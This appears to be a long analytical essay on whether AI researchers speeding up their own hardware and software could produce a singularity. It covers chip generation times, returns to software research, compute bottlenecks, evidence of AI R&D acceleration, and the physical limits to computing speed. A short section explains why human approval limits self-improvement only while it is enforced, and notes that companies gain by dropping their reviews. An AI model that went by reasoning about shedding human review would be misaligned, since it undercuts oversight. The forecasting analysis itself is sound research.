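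The original countdown meets both conditions because its generation time halves in every round. The fixed-step model fails the Zeno condition. A shrinking doubling time is not enough to meet that condition. If researchers squared their speed every six months, the doubling time would fall towards zero, but each round would still take six months. Rising growth rates do not show that a singularity is coming either. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would remain finite at every date.

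Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around it in seconds, but these are a tiny part of what makes AI better, and the improvements would soon run out. Better training methods take months, and new chip-making machines can take decades. If the generation time reaches a minimum, a fixed gain per generation produces linear growth, and a fixed percentage gain produces exponential growth. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible. In that case, progress would start at the human rate, accelerate while AIs shortened the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential, and then level off near some ceiling.

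The theorem is sound, but it is less useful for predicting the near future than for determining whether there is ever a singularity. Suppose the fixed step in the earlier example starts at six months and gets 10% shorter each generation. The fixed steps then take five years in total, and there is a singularity after eight years. If the step instead shrinks to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its original length, there is no singularity. Yet the first ten doublings take only 4.5 years in this second case, compared with about 6.3 years in the first.

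The exponential outcome also assumes that each round brings the same percentage gain, which might not hold for very fast researchers. At speed 8, a six-month wait for the factory gives them four subjective years to think, enough for more than two further doublings. At speed 64 it gives them 32 years, enough for about 21 doublings. If they could use all this thinking in their next design, each generation would bring a larger percentage gain than the one before. Speed would then grow faster than exponentially, though still without a singularity. Ord gets the same kind of growth from an equation with a fixed delay.

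How far ahead researchers could plan depends on how much they need to learn from the chips still in the factory. One commenter on *Sustained Strong Recursion* believed strongly that the bottleneck in moving to smaller circuits was getting them to work reliably. If researchers can discover one generation's problems only by making it, they can't plan several generations ahead, and one doubling per round is a fair assumption.

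Ord does not find slower growth reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast, without a singularity, each year would still bring a decade of progress. He suggests it may be worth requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, because these determine how far the acceleration can go.

### Faster factories and instruments

Research could also shorten the physical steps. Hutter expects factory machines to keep making the hardware, while the AIs design better computers and better machines to build them.

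Some of the fixed time looks easy to remove. Semiconductor Engineering reports that waiting between steps is the biggest contributor to a wafer's time in the factory, partly because companies keep their expensive machines as busy as possible. A factory with plenty of idle machines can run close to the raw processing time. A commenter on the article wrote that factories often aim for two to three times that minimum. If a factory meets this target, removing all the waiting would cut an 80-day run to between 27 and 40 days. Two runs, including the time to make masks, would then take about three months instead of six, and ten doublings would take about five and a half years instead of eight.

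Factories can make this saving only once, and over the longer term chips have taken more time to make. Scanners, the machines that print circuits onto wafers, went from about 100 wafers an hour to 275, but production still slowed because each generation of chips needed more layers and more passes per layer. A new technology can reverse this for a while. ASML, which makes the scanners, expected extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to save at least a month on 7-nanometer chips. But if the fixed step started at six months and grew by 10% per generation, ten doublings would take 11 years, and each later doubling would take longer than the one before.

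Yudkowsky argues that the past is a poor guide here because companies had little reason to build much faster sensors and manipulators while slow human brains limited the work. He expects investment to shift towards equipment once it becomes the bottleneck. *Sustained Strong Recursion* therefore gives sensors and manipulators their own research curve, R_sm(y), and replaces the usual equation with dy/dt = R_sm(y). For example, if equipment doubled in speed after every eight years of work, and researchers could work no faster than their equipment, the singularity would come after about 11.5 years instead of 2.9.

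This equation still leads to a singularity only because it lets equipment become infinitely fast. It is a reply to the claim that physical work can never speed up, but not to Ord's claim that some minimum time will remain.

Yudkowsky argues that equipment is not the usual limit on research today. Most laboratories close overnight so that researchers can sleep, which would make little sense if instruments were the bottleneck. Particle accelerators and large telescopes are exceptions, because physicists and astronomers schedule every minute of their time. He says that doubling the speed of all astronomers would only make them more frustrated about telescope time. By this test, chip manufacturing is more like astronomy than like the average laboratory, because wafers already queue for the machines.

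He also concedes that building new equipment takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm, and compares the effect to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. More than 99% of the reactor's neutrons came out immediately, but these alone were not quite enough to reach that threshold. The reaction needed the other 0.6% to grow, and these came out after a delay, so it doubled only every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had passed the threshold by the same margin, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In the same way, a small amount of slow physical work could hold back fast researchers if they can't continue without it.

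### Simulation in place of experiments

Researchers could avoid some physical tests by running simulations on their own improving hardware. Yudkowsky's main example in 2013 was predicting the shapes of proteins. An AI that could predict them by calculation alone might order custom proteins from online laboratories, some of which promised delivery in 72 hours, and use them to build molecular factories. The factories would make much faster processors without the conventional chip industry. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since made protein structures far easier to predict, but nobody has built such factories, so prediction was evidently not the only obstacle.

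Simulation can also become a step that does not speed up. *The Curve of Capability*, an online essay, claims that each generation of chips needs twice the computing power of the last to design in a given amount of time. If that is right, the larger calculation uses up the whole gain from faster hardware. A month of simulation today would still take a month ten generations later, while the time researchers spent thinking shrank to almost nothing. Even with no other delays, a process that originally took two years could never become more than 24 times as fast.

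The dispute between Yudkowsky and Jed, the former Intel engineer, over the value of faster simulators therefore matters for P4 as well as P1. When clock speeds stopped rising around 2004, growth in transistor numbers did not slow sharply. It should have if simulations that had to run in sequence had limited the industry's pace.

Simulations that can run on many machines at once are a weaker obstacle, because companies can buy more machines. Jed's point that such software is hard to write may hold for particular programs, but it would be a strange coincidence if parallel software had improved at exactly the rate needed to keep Moore's law steady. Simulation seems more likely to be one of several limits on human engineers, but it could become the main limit for AI researchers whose thinking takes days instead of years.

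### Human approval and human work

Any task that only people can do, or that a law or company reserves for people, is also part of the fixed time. Suppose people must do 10% of the thinking in the standard six-month example, which is about eight weeks of work per generation. Ten doublings then take 9.2 years instead of 8, and the long-run doubling time rises from six months to nearly eight months.

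Approval works the same way. A one-month review of each new generation would add only ten months to ten doublings, but it would limit researchers to one generation a month even if factories could deliver instantly. Ord lists enforced pauses and limits on monthly capability growth among possible restrictions on self-improving AI. If chips take at least six months per generation, there is also time to intervene between generations, since Yudkowsky estimates that powerful governments react within weeks or months.

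Human review, unlike the time a chemical reaction takes, is a limit only while someone enforces it. Hutter expects people to play a shrinking part in making computers because people are too slow, and the faster a company's AIs became, the more it would gain by dropping its reviews. Human approval could therefore be a firm limit if every competitor had to observe it, but it is otherwise hard to count on.

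### AI tools in chip design

Chip designers already use AI, but the figures for how much time it saves come from companies that sell the tools. Cadence, which supplies chip-design software, mentions a saving of two months on an advanced chip project. That would be 6 to 8% of the 24 to 36 months such a project traditionally takes.

*3D Chips* (Kapoor, 2025), an article published by Synopsys, reports that the chip company Socionext completed two "tape-outs", or finished designs ready for manufacture, within seven months of starting work on a chip made of two stacked layers. But a fast project is weak evidence about AI, because ready-made circuit blocks and good conventional software also save time. SemiWiki describes the project as a sign that this kind of chip is maturing, but warns that manufacturing defects, testing and packaging remain obstacles to mass production after a quick tape-out.

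In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, one blogger goes further and predicts that many chip projects will take only six to nine months. The blogger also expects faster design to make production constraints more visible, as the fixed-step model implies.

In the model, if AI tools remove two months from the original thinking time, the saving halves with each generation, because the researchers would have done that work faster anyway. The total saving over ten doublings is about four months. Removing two months of factory time from every generation would save twenty months.

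## Running the argument on software instead of chips

AI researchers who improve only their own software don't have to wait for a factory to make new chips. A better program can run on every computer in a data center the same day. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work of a given quality that a fixed stock of hardware can do. When it doubles, the same chips can run the same AI researchers twice as fast, or run twice as many of them.

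Yudkowsky expected this route to come first because work on new chips takes longer to produce gains. In his 2013 scenario, an AI turns to faster processors only after it has used up the quick gains from better code and from computers that already exist, and by then it is a much better engineer. The software loop therefore only has to last until the slower work on hardware starts to produce gains.

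### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, turned this idea into a question about growth rates. They assume that AIs can do all of AI research, which is P2, and ask whether each improvement in software brings enough extra research to pay for the next one. The equation is the one for research that gets harder as it advances, with software efficiency E in place of computing speed:

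dE/dt = k L^a E^(1−b)

As before, L is research effort, a measures how much extra effort helps, and b measures how quickly the work gets harder. On a fixed stock of chips C, as Ord explains, the amount of AI labor is simply C × E. Putting this in place of L and dividing by E gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

(1/E) dE/dt = k C^a E^(a−b)

The growth rate rises along with E only if a is greater than b. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = a/b, called the returns to software research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the research more than doubles efficiency, which supplies more than enough AI labor for the next doubling. If r is below 1, the AIs keep improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

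Historical growth rates give an estimate of r without separate values for a and b. During steady growth, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, the growth rates given earlier make r about 5. For AI software, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates of efficiency growth into a continuous rate of 92% a year, or about 2.5-fold. Research effort, measured by staff at the leading laboratories, grew at a continuous rate of 86% a year, or about 2.4-fold. This makes r about 1.07, barely above the threshold.

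Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. The table adds other estimates that Tadepalli collected, including those of Ho and Whitfill (2025) and Forethought. The last column uses a = 1, as the calculations for chips did.

| Evidence | r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| AI software, four estimates combined | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter |
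| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |
| Transistor density (Bloom and colleagues) | 5 | 2.6–7.2 | 43% shorter |

Moving from chips to software therefore makes each round of improvement much quicker, but it also puts the returns much closer to the point where progress stops accelerating.

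The two kinds of progress can also help each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation that follows recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. If software alone is almost enough to cause explosive growth, a modest contribution from other fields could make up the difference.

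### More research of the same quality

The software model is a descendant of the speed explosion because the amount of research grows while the quality of the researchers stays the same. Ord points out that a model of this kind really describes an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, "a labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. He also regards it as something of a lower bound, since AIs could spend part of their effort on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

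Like Solomonoff's equations, the model treats doubling the number of researchers the same as doubling their speed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual reasoning, which is that returns are strong enough for an explosion if algorithm quality has grown faster than the research inputs behind it. But past growth in inputs came from hiring more people, which causes duplicated work that faster researchers would avoid.

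When r is close to 1, this difference can decide whether progress accelerates. Suppose a is 3/4 for extra people, a value Bloom and colleagues tried for chips, and 1 for extra speed. If r is 1.07, each doubling of efficiency takes 3% less time than the last when the AIs use it to run more copies, and 19% less when they use it to think faster. With the estimate from chess, each doubling takes 11% longer than the last with more copies, but 6% less time with faster thinking. Faster thinking could therefore sustain an explosion that more copies alone would not, as long as everything else in the research keeps up.

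Tadepalli objects to the standard model because it also implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. So he adds a second requirement, that the share of research tasks AIs can do at all must also grow fast enough. Otherwise, the tasks left to people will limit overall progress.

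To estimate how fast this share grows, he uses the length of task, in human working time, that AIs can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, though he credits less than half of that growth to software. By his estimate, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. In his central case, the share grows comfortably fast enough, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both requirements hold in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. If P2 is true and AIs can already do every task, only the efficiency requirement remains, and 56% of the combinations meet it.

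### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

AI researchers learn a great deal by training and testing models, which takes computing power. A team that thinks ten times as fast on the same chips might spend most of its time waiting for results. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* lists this dependence on computing power among the things that could block the feedback loop, along with the rising difficulty of finding new algorithms.

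How much this weakens the argument depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. If the two contribute equally to progress and have grown equally fast in the past, doubling the amount of thought while the number of experiments stays fixed raises research output by only 41%. Every value of r then falls by half, which puts all the central estimates for software in the table below 1. If thought can't replace experiments at all, research eventually goes no faster than the experiments do.

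Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, so they don't settle the question. His 49% figure doesn't account for this problem, because his model counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers.

The best reply to this objection is that better software also lets many experiments run with less computing power. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can test twice as many ideas at that quality. When the number of experiments grows as fast as the amount of thinking, r returns to its original value. Fast researchers could also plan each test more carefully. At 50 times human speed, a week-long experiment gives them almost a year to analyze earlier results and design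 the next one.

Neither reply works well for tests that need most of a company's chips. Some methods succeed in small models and fail in large ones, and researchers may be unable to tell which without a large run. The measured values of r are probably too high here as well. Laboratories acquired far more computing power while they hired more people, so dividing by the growth in staff attributes to the researchers some progress that extra experiments made possible. Of the obstacles to a software explosion, the need for computing power to run experiments seems the most likely to stop the acceleration altogether.

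### Training time and the ceiling on efficiency

Training a new model often takes months of physical time, which software progress can shorten. If the first run takes three months and training efficiency doubles each generation, later runs for a model of the same quality take 1.5 months, then 0.75, and so on. The total stays under six months however many runs there are. Ord reports that Eth and Davidson considered a similar loop but didn't suggest that it could continue indefinitely. Ord expects training time to reach some minimum, which would rule out a singularity.

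Developers may also prefer to use the gain to train a better model. If so, each run still takes three months, and ten generations take at least two and a half years. But some improvements need no new training run. Speculative decoding, for example, makes a model write faster without changing its weights.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* expects an explosion to take months, partly because experiments and training runs take time. Early discussions asked whether it could happen overnight, which few people now find plausible. Training time is therefore a good objection to an overnight explosion but a weak one to a large acceleration.

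Efficiency on given hardware must also have a ceiling, since any useful calculation takes at least some operations. Ord distinguishes several possible ceilings. For instance, the best possible neural network might be far less capable than some other kind of program on the same chips, and progress might stall before reaching even that network because of limitations in the AI that started the process.

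If software efficiency grows sixfold a year, three years of progress multiply it by 216, and ten years by about 60 million. Compressing either amount of progress into one year requires the limits of software to be at least that far above the starting point. This helps to explain why Forethought, which treats the distance to those limits as one of the main unknowns, considers compressing three years into one much more likely than compressing ten. Past AI progress also came partly from more hardware, so software would need to gain even more to match it on a fixed stock of chips.

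### Evidence on the pace of progress

The sixfold rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), who compared models across many benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which lets developers reach a given level of ability with less computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) starts from a nearly identical figure, a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, and adds that the efficiency of running models may be growing even faster.

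The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency growth. With staff growing at 86% a year, sixfold annual growth in efficiency would put r at about 2.1, compared with 1.07 for 2.5-fold growth. If AIs with the research capacity of today's laboratories then took over, and a were 1, ten doublings of efficiency would take about a year at the sixfold rate and about six years at the 2.5-fold rate. Tadepalli uses a range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, and finds that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all his other inputs combined.

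None of these rates measures the effect of faster researchers. People did most of the research behind them, while the number of researchers and their computing power both grew. Training efficiency is also only a proxy for the quantity in the model, which is how efficiently AI researchers run once they exist.

More direct evidence comes from companies that use AI in their own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence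 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

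In its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code.

Researchers can use AI heavily for coding without speeding up their research much. If writing code took up a fifth of research time, even instant code would make research only 1.25 times as fast. That speed-up could easily be too small to distinguish from the noise in any measure of AI progress, particularly if the research was getting harder at the same time.

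By late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing recursive self-improvement, in which AIs help design and train their successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company's assistants may have improved quickly since October, or he may have been using a looser standard than the October report. An interview is also weaker evidence than a published report.

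The findings about both companies concern the overall pace of AI progress, while the speed argument holds capability fixed and is about how much research gets done. Newer versions of the companies' AI assistants were also better at the work, ran in larger numbers and sometimes wrote faster, and people still directed them. Even a confirmed doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress would therefore not show how much of the increase came from the assistants' speed.

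A cleaner test is possible, because companies already offer the same model at different speeds. A laboratory could give two teams of AI researchers the same model, number of copies and computing power for experiments, but let one team think five times as fast. If the faster team made nearly five times as much progress in a month, that would support P4 for software research. If it made only slightly more progress, it would probably have been waiting for its experiments to finish.

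## Physical limits on how fast a mind can run

P5 requires the doublings to continue long enough to matter. In the strongest form of P5, they never end, so the AI researchers would complete infinitely many computing steps within the four years. Computer scientists call a machine that does this a Zeno machine, after the Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea, whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many parts.

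### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

In 1927, the mathematician Hermann Weyl described a machine that completes each step in half the time of the one before. Svozil quotes the passage in *The Church-Turing thesis as a guiding principle for physics*. The machine gives its first result after half a minute, the second a quarter of a minute later, the third an eighth of a minute after that, and so on. Within one minute it has checked every whole number. By running any ordinary program at this accelerating rate for a minute, it could also find out whether the program ever stops, which no ordinary computer can do in general.

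Svozil argues that a Zeno machine's ability to determine whether any program will stop leads to a contradiction. A program could use the machine to predict whether the program itself will stop, then do the opposite. But this shows only that a Zeno machine can't make this prediction for programs that use a Zeno machine themselves. It could still do so for ordinary programs, so the case against such machines has to come from physics.

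*Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) gives two physical reasons why a machine cannot keep speeding up forever. Parts that cover the same distance in ever less time would eventually have to move faster than light, and parts that shrink to avoid this become so small that quantum effects interfere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quantifies the problem in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005). Most physicists consider it meaningless to discuss times shorter than the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. If a machine's first step takes a second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, the step time falls below the Planck time in fewer than 150 steps.

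The countdown starts with a generation of two years and halves each time, so the 171st generation would have to finish in less than the Planck time. The limit comes sooner, because each generation includes a huge number of steps of thought. If one step takes a hundredth of a second at human speed, roughly the time between two firings of a busy neuron, it would shrink to the Planck time after about 137 doublings of speed.

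In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten argues from experience rather than physics. He knows of no theoretical reason to expect doubling times to shrink to zero, and he finds virtually nothing in nature or society that grows faster than exponentially.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that most measures of human output have grown faster than exponentially over the long run. Annual population growth, for example, rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%. This is a good answer to Felten's historical claim, and the first four premises would supply the theoretical reason Felten found missing. Felten is still right that there will be no literal singularity, and Christiano agrees that growth rates can't keep rising forever.

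### Energy and the number of operations

Physicists have also tried to calculate how fast a computer of a given size could run. In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's equation E = mc² with the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, under which a faster measurement of energy is less exact. He concluded that a machine of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where h is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. Bremermann assumed that the machine could use its entire mass as energy for signals, and he called his result a conjecture.

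In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin proved a limit on how quickly a physical system can change from one state to another that is completely distinguishable from it. A system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible level takes at least h/4E seconds to make one such change, where h is Planck's constant. Over a long sequence of different states, it can make at most 2E/h changes a second. Adding one joule of energy to a computer therefore allows at most about 3 × 10³³ more operations a second.

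The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the theorem to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-liter "ultimate laptop" in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). He used the rate for a bit that flips back and forth between two states, which is twice the rate for a long sequence of states.

| Bound | Formula | Limit for one kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Bremermann | mc²/h | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second |
| Margolus and Levitin | 2E/h | 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ changes of state a second |
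| Lloyd | 4E/h | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second |

The last two rows also assume that all the mass is available as energy (E = mc²). Lloyd compares the inside of such a laptop to a thermonuclear explosion, and admits that packaging alone would make it hard to build. Real computers come nowhere near these limits, because almost all their energy remains in the mass of their particles. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) notes that they also move millions of electrons for each logical operation.

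Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. If every atomic nucleus in a one-kilogram computer stored one bit, and each bit could flip about 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

None of these figures is a strict limit on computing speed. The theorem limits changes between distinguishable states, and many later writers assumed that every operation needs at least one such change. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that this assumption can fail by designing quantum systems that perform any number of operations while passing through only a few distinguishable states. The whole calculation then takes roughly as long as the theorem requires for flipping one bit. Jordan concludes that deriving a real speed limit requires further assumptions, such as limits on how densely matter can hold information and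 how fast signals can travel.

### Heat and reversible computing

A computer also has to get rid of its heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-kilowatt chip can erase at most 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second.

Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so nobody can tell from the 0 which pair went in. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible operations, which lose no information and so have no minimum energy requirement.

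Reversible computing saves energy, but it does so by running slowly. Ordinary chips discharge their transistors quickly and lose most of the stored energy as heat. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), reversible circuits could avoid much of this loss, but engineers would have to redesign the chips substantially.

In the simplest model of a reversible circuit, an operation that takes ten times as long produces a tenth of the heat. Each gate also performs a tenth as many operations per second, so it gives off a hundredth of the heat per second. The same cooling system can then handle a hundred times as many gates, which together perform ten times as many operations per second. But operations that must run one after another take ten times as long, so reversible computing would be better suited to running more AI researchers than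 to running faster ones.

Even a reversible computer has to erase its errors. Lloyd calculates that the ultimate laptop would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. At that error rate it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun.

### Total operations and serial speed

The bounds on operations per second are a poor guide to how fast a single mind can think, because many slow gates can perform as many operations per second as a few fast ones. If a designer divides a fixed amount of energy equally among N gates, each runs at 1/N the speed of a single gate given all the energy, so the total number of operations per second stays the same.

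Serial speed depends on distance as well as energy. When the ultimate laptop uses all of its memory, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, each bit can flip about 10¹⁹ times a second. Light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross the laptop's 10 centimeters, long enough for each bit to flip nearly ten billion times. The parts of the machine therefore have to do most of their work without receiving signals from one another.

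If every step of a calculation needed a signal from the opposite side of the laptop, it could complete only about three billion steps a second, which is similar to the clock rate of an ordinary desktop chip. Such a calculation could use almost none of the laptop's 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Signals take less time to travel across a smaller computer. Lloyd considers the extreme case, a one-kilogram computer that collapses into a black hole with a radius of about 10⁻²⁷ meters. A signal could then get around the machine in about the time a bit takes to flip, so the computation would be entirely serial. But the black hole would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and nobody knows whether it could compute anything useful.

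Gravity may lower the serial limit further. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds for a machine like Lloyd's that are about a thousand times lower than his for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing. Even these bounds are far beyond any computer engineers know how to build, so signal travel time is the more practical problem.

### Signal delay between fast minds

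For a mind that runs a million times faster than a person, one subjective second lasts a microsecond, and light travels only 300 meters in that time. A message to the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometers away along the surface, takes at least 67 milliseconds, or about 18.5 hours of the mind's subjective time.

The table gives the shortest possible one-way delay in subjective time.

| Distance | Speed 1,000 | Speed 1 million | Speed 1 billion |
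|---|---|---|---|
| 300 meters (a large data center) | 1 millisecond | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 50 kilometers (a large city) | 0.2 seconds | 2.8 minutes | 1.9 days |
| 4,000 kilometers (across the United States) | 13 seconds | 3.7 hours | 5 months |
| 20,000 kilometers (the far side of the Earth) | 67 seconds | 18.5 hours | 2.1 years |

Light is about a third slower in optical fiber, which makes every delay about 50% longer.

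At speed 1,000, researchers on different continents could still work together by exchanging messages. At speed 1 million, getting an answer from the far side of the Earth would take a subjective day and a half, so a worldwide research community would have to work much as scientists did by letter. At speed 1 billion, a new result would take about two subjective years to reach the far side of the Earth. In the standard example, researchers at each site could design their next generation of computers in that time. They would often be solving problems that another site had already solved.

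Very fast researchers would therefore have a strong reason to gather at one site. But packing the computers closer together makes them harder to cool, and running them more slowly to reduce the heat would defeat the purpose. Beyond some speed, a large community has to split into groups that work mostly on their own. Adding more groups then leads to duplicated work, as in a population explosion.

In ordinary time, however, the delays between sites are very short. If each generation of research needed 10,000 exchanges with the far side of the Earth, each waiting for the previous answer, the exchanges would take about 22 minutes in total. Because this delay is the same in every generation, it would prevent a singularity, but it would add less than four hours to the first ten doublings. Factories are a far greater obstacle to those doublings.

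Delays inside a mind could matter sooner, because its parts have to communicate constantly. The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at about 100 meters a second, and light is three million times faster. A computer the size of a brain could therefore run up to about three million times as fast as a brain before light delays constrained it as much as nerve delays constrain people. A mind spread across a 300-meter data center would reach that point at only about 1,500 times the speed of a brain. Large minds might have to run more slowly than small ones, or let their parts work more independently.

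### How far the limits are from human speed

Chalmers and Hutter accept that physics rules out infinite speed, but reply that a large finite speed-up would be enough. Hutter imagines people or AIs turning the whole planet into "computronium", the best computer that physics allows. He thinks this would be a reasonable approximation to a true singularity.

Chips are still extremely far from the physical limits, but most of the remaining room is for performing more operations at once. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock rate of 1.83 gigahertz. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each clock cycle, a fraction Ho and colleagues consider typical of practical devices, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switching operations a second.

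| | H100 | Lloyd's computer of ordinary matter | Doublings between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations a second | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 10⁴⁰ | 69 |
| Steps a second in one place | 1.8 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 19 |

Nineteen doublings would make a mind about 500,000 times as fast if all of its steps sped up equally. They probably would not, because light travels only 0.3 micrometers in 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Steps could follow one another at that interval only if each one depended solely on information from within that distance.

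Hutter's planet-sized computer has the same problem, since light takes more than 40 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter. He distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever better computer, from an outward explosion, in which more and more matter becomes computers of a fixed quality. Outward growth mostly adds minds and moves them further apart. The speed explosion needs inward growth, which reaches its limit when the available matter has become the best possible computer.

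Even so, the reply answers the objection from fundamental physics. Going by the signal-delay figures, a compact mind could run thousands of times faster than a person without approaching the limit set by the speed of light. Chalmers also seems right to doubt that human brains are close to the limits, since they send signals millions of times more slowly than physics allows. The more immediate question is whether engineers can build the necessary chips.

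### How much present chip technology can improve

Ho and colleagues estimated the best energy efficiency that CMOS chips could reach. CMOS is the kind of circuit in nearly all of today's processors. They considered three ways in which these circuits lose energy:

- Switching transistors. A reliable transistor needs roughly 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy, and even a very simple calculation with 4-bit numbers requires about 30 switches.
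- Charging wires. Transistors have become smaller and use less energy, but the total length of wire on a chip has grown. The charge that each centimeter of wire holds has hardly changed in one or two decades.
- Leakage. Transistors let some current through even when they are not switching.

Together these give a limit of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023, which leaves between seven and eight doublings. Ho and colleagues aimed to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, and an error that large would lower the number to about four or raise it to about eleven. Measured doubling times for chips are about two to three years, so the industry has probably used up one or two of these doublings since 2023.

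Components can also shrink only so far. The H100's transistors share about eight square centimeters of silicon, so each has a square about 100 nanometers wide. Shrinking that square to 10 nanometers wide, or about 40 silicon atoms, would double density between six and seven times. Shrinking it to a single atom would allow about 17 doublings in total, but nobody knows how to build a working processor on that scale. Stacking transistors in layers could increase density further, but it would make the heat harder to remove.

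Packing transistors more densely also increases capacity more than it reduces signal delay. Fitting a hundred times as many transistors into the same area puts neighbors ten times closer together, so they can exchange signals at most ten times as often. Almost seven doublings of density therefore yield at most a little over three doublings of speed.

These limits matter much more to P5 than Lloyd's do. If six or seven doublings of energy efficiency remain, and designers could turn all of them into faster thinking, AI researchers would become 64 to 128 times as fast. The actual speedup would probably be smaller, because chips use energy most efficiently when they run fairly slowly, and because today's language models spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

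New technologies could raise the limit. In a second post for Princeton CITP, Felten describes a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement in computing power over several decades, or about 33 doublings. Few engineers at the start could have known which inventions would make the later doublings possible. Similarly unexpected inventions could happen again, and researchers who think 64 times as fast would have far more time to look for them. But those inventions would have to improve serial speed, not just total computing power.

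P5 therefore looks reasonable for about three doublings and possible for six or seven, assuming hardware gains still make individual minds faster. Ten doublings would probably require a different kind of chip, unless the CMOS estimate is too pessimistic. A ceiling this low would leave most of the standard countdown's timetable unchanged, but the researchers would be tens of times faster than people instead of thousands.

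## Why the argument needs no claim about quality of thought

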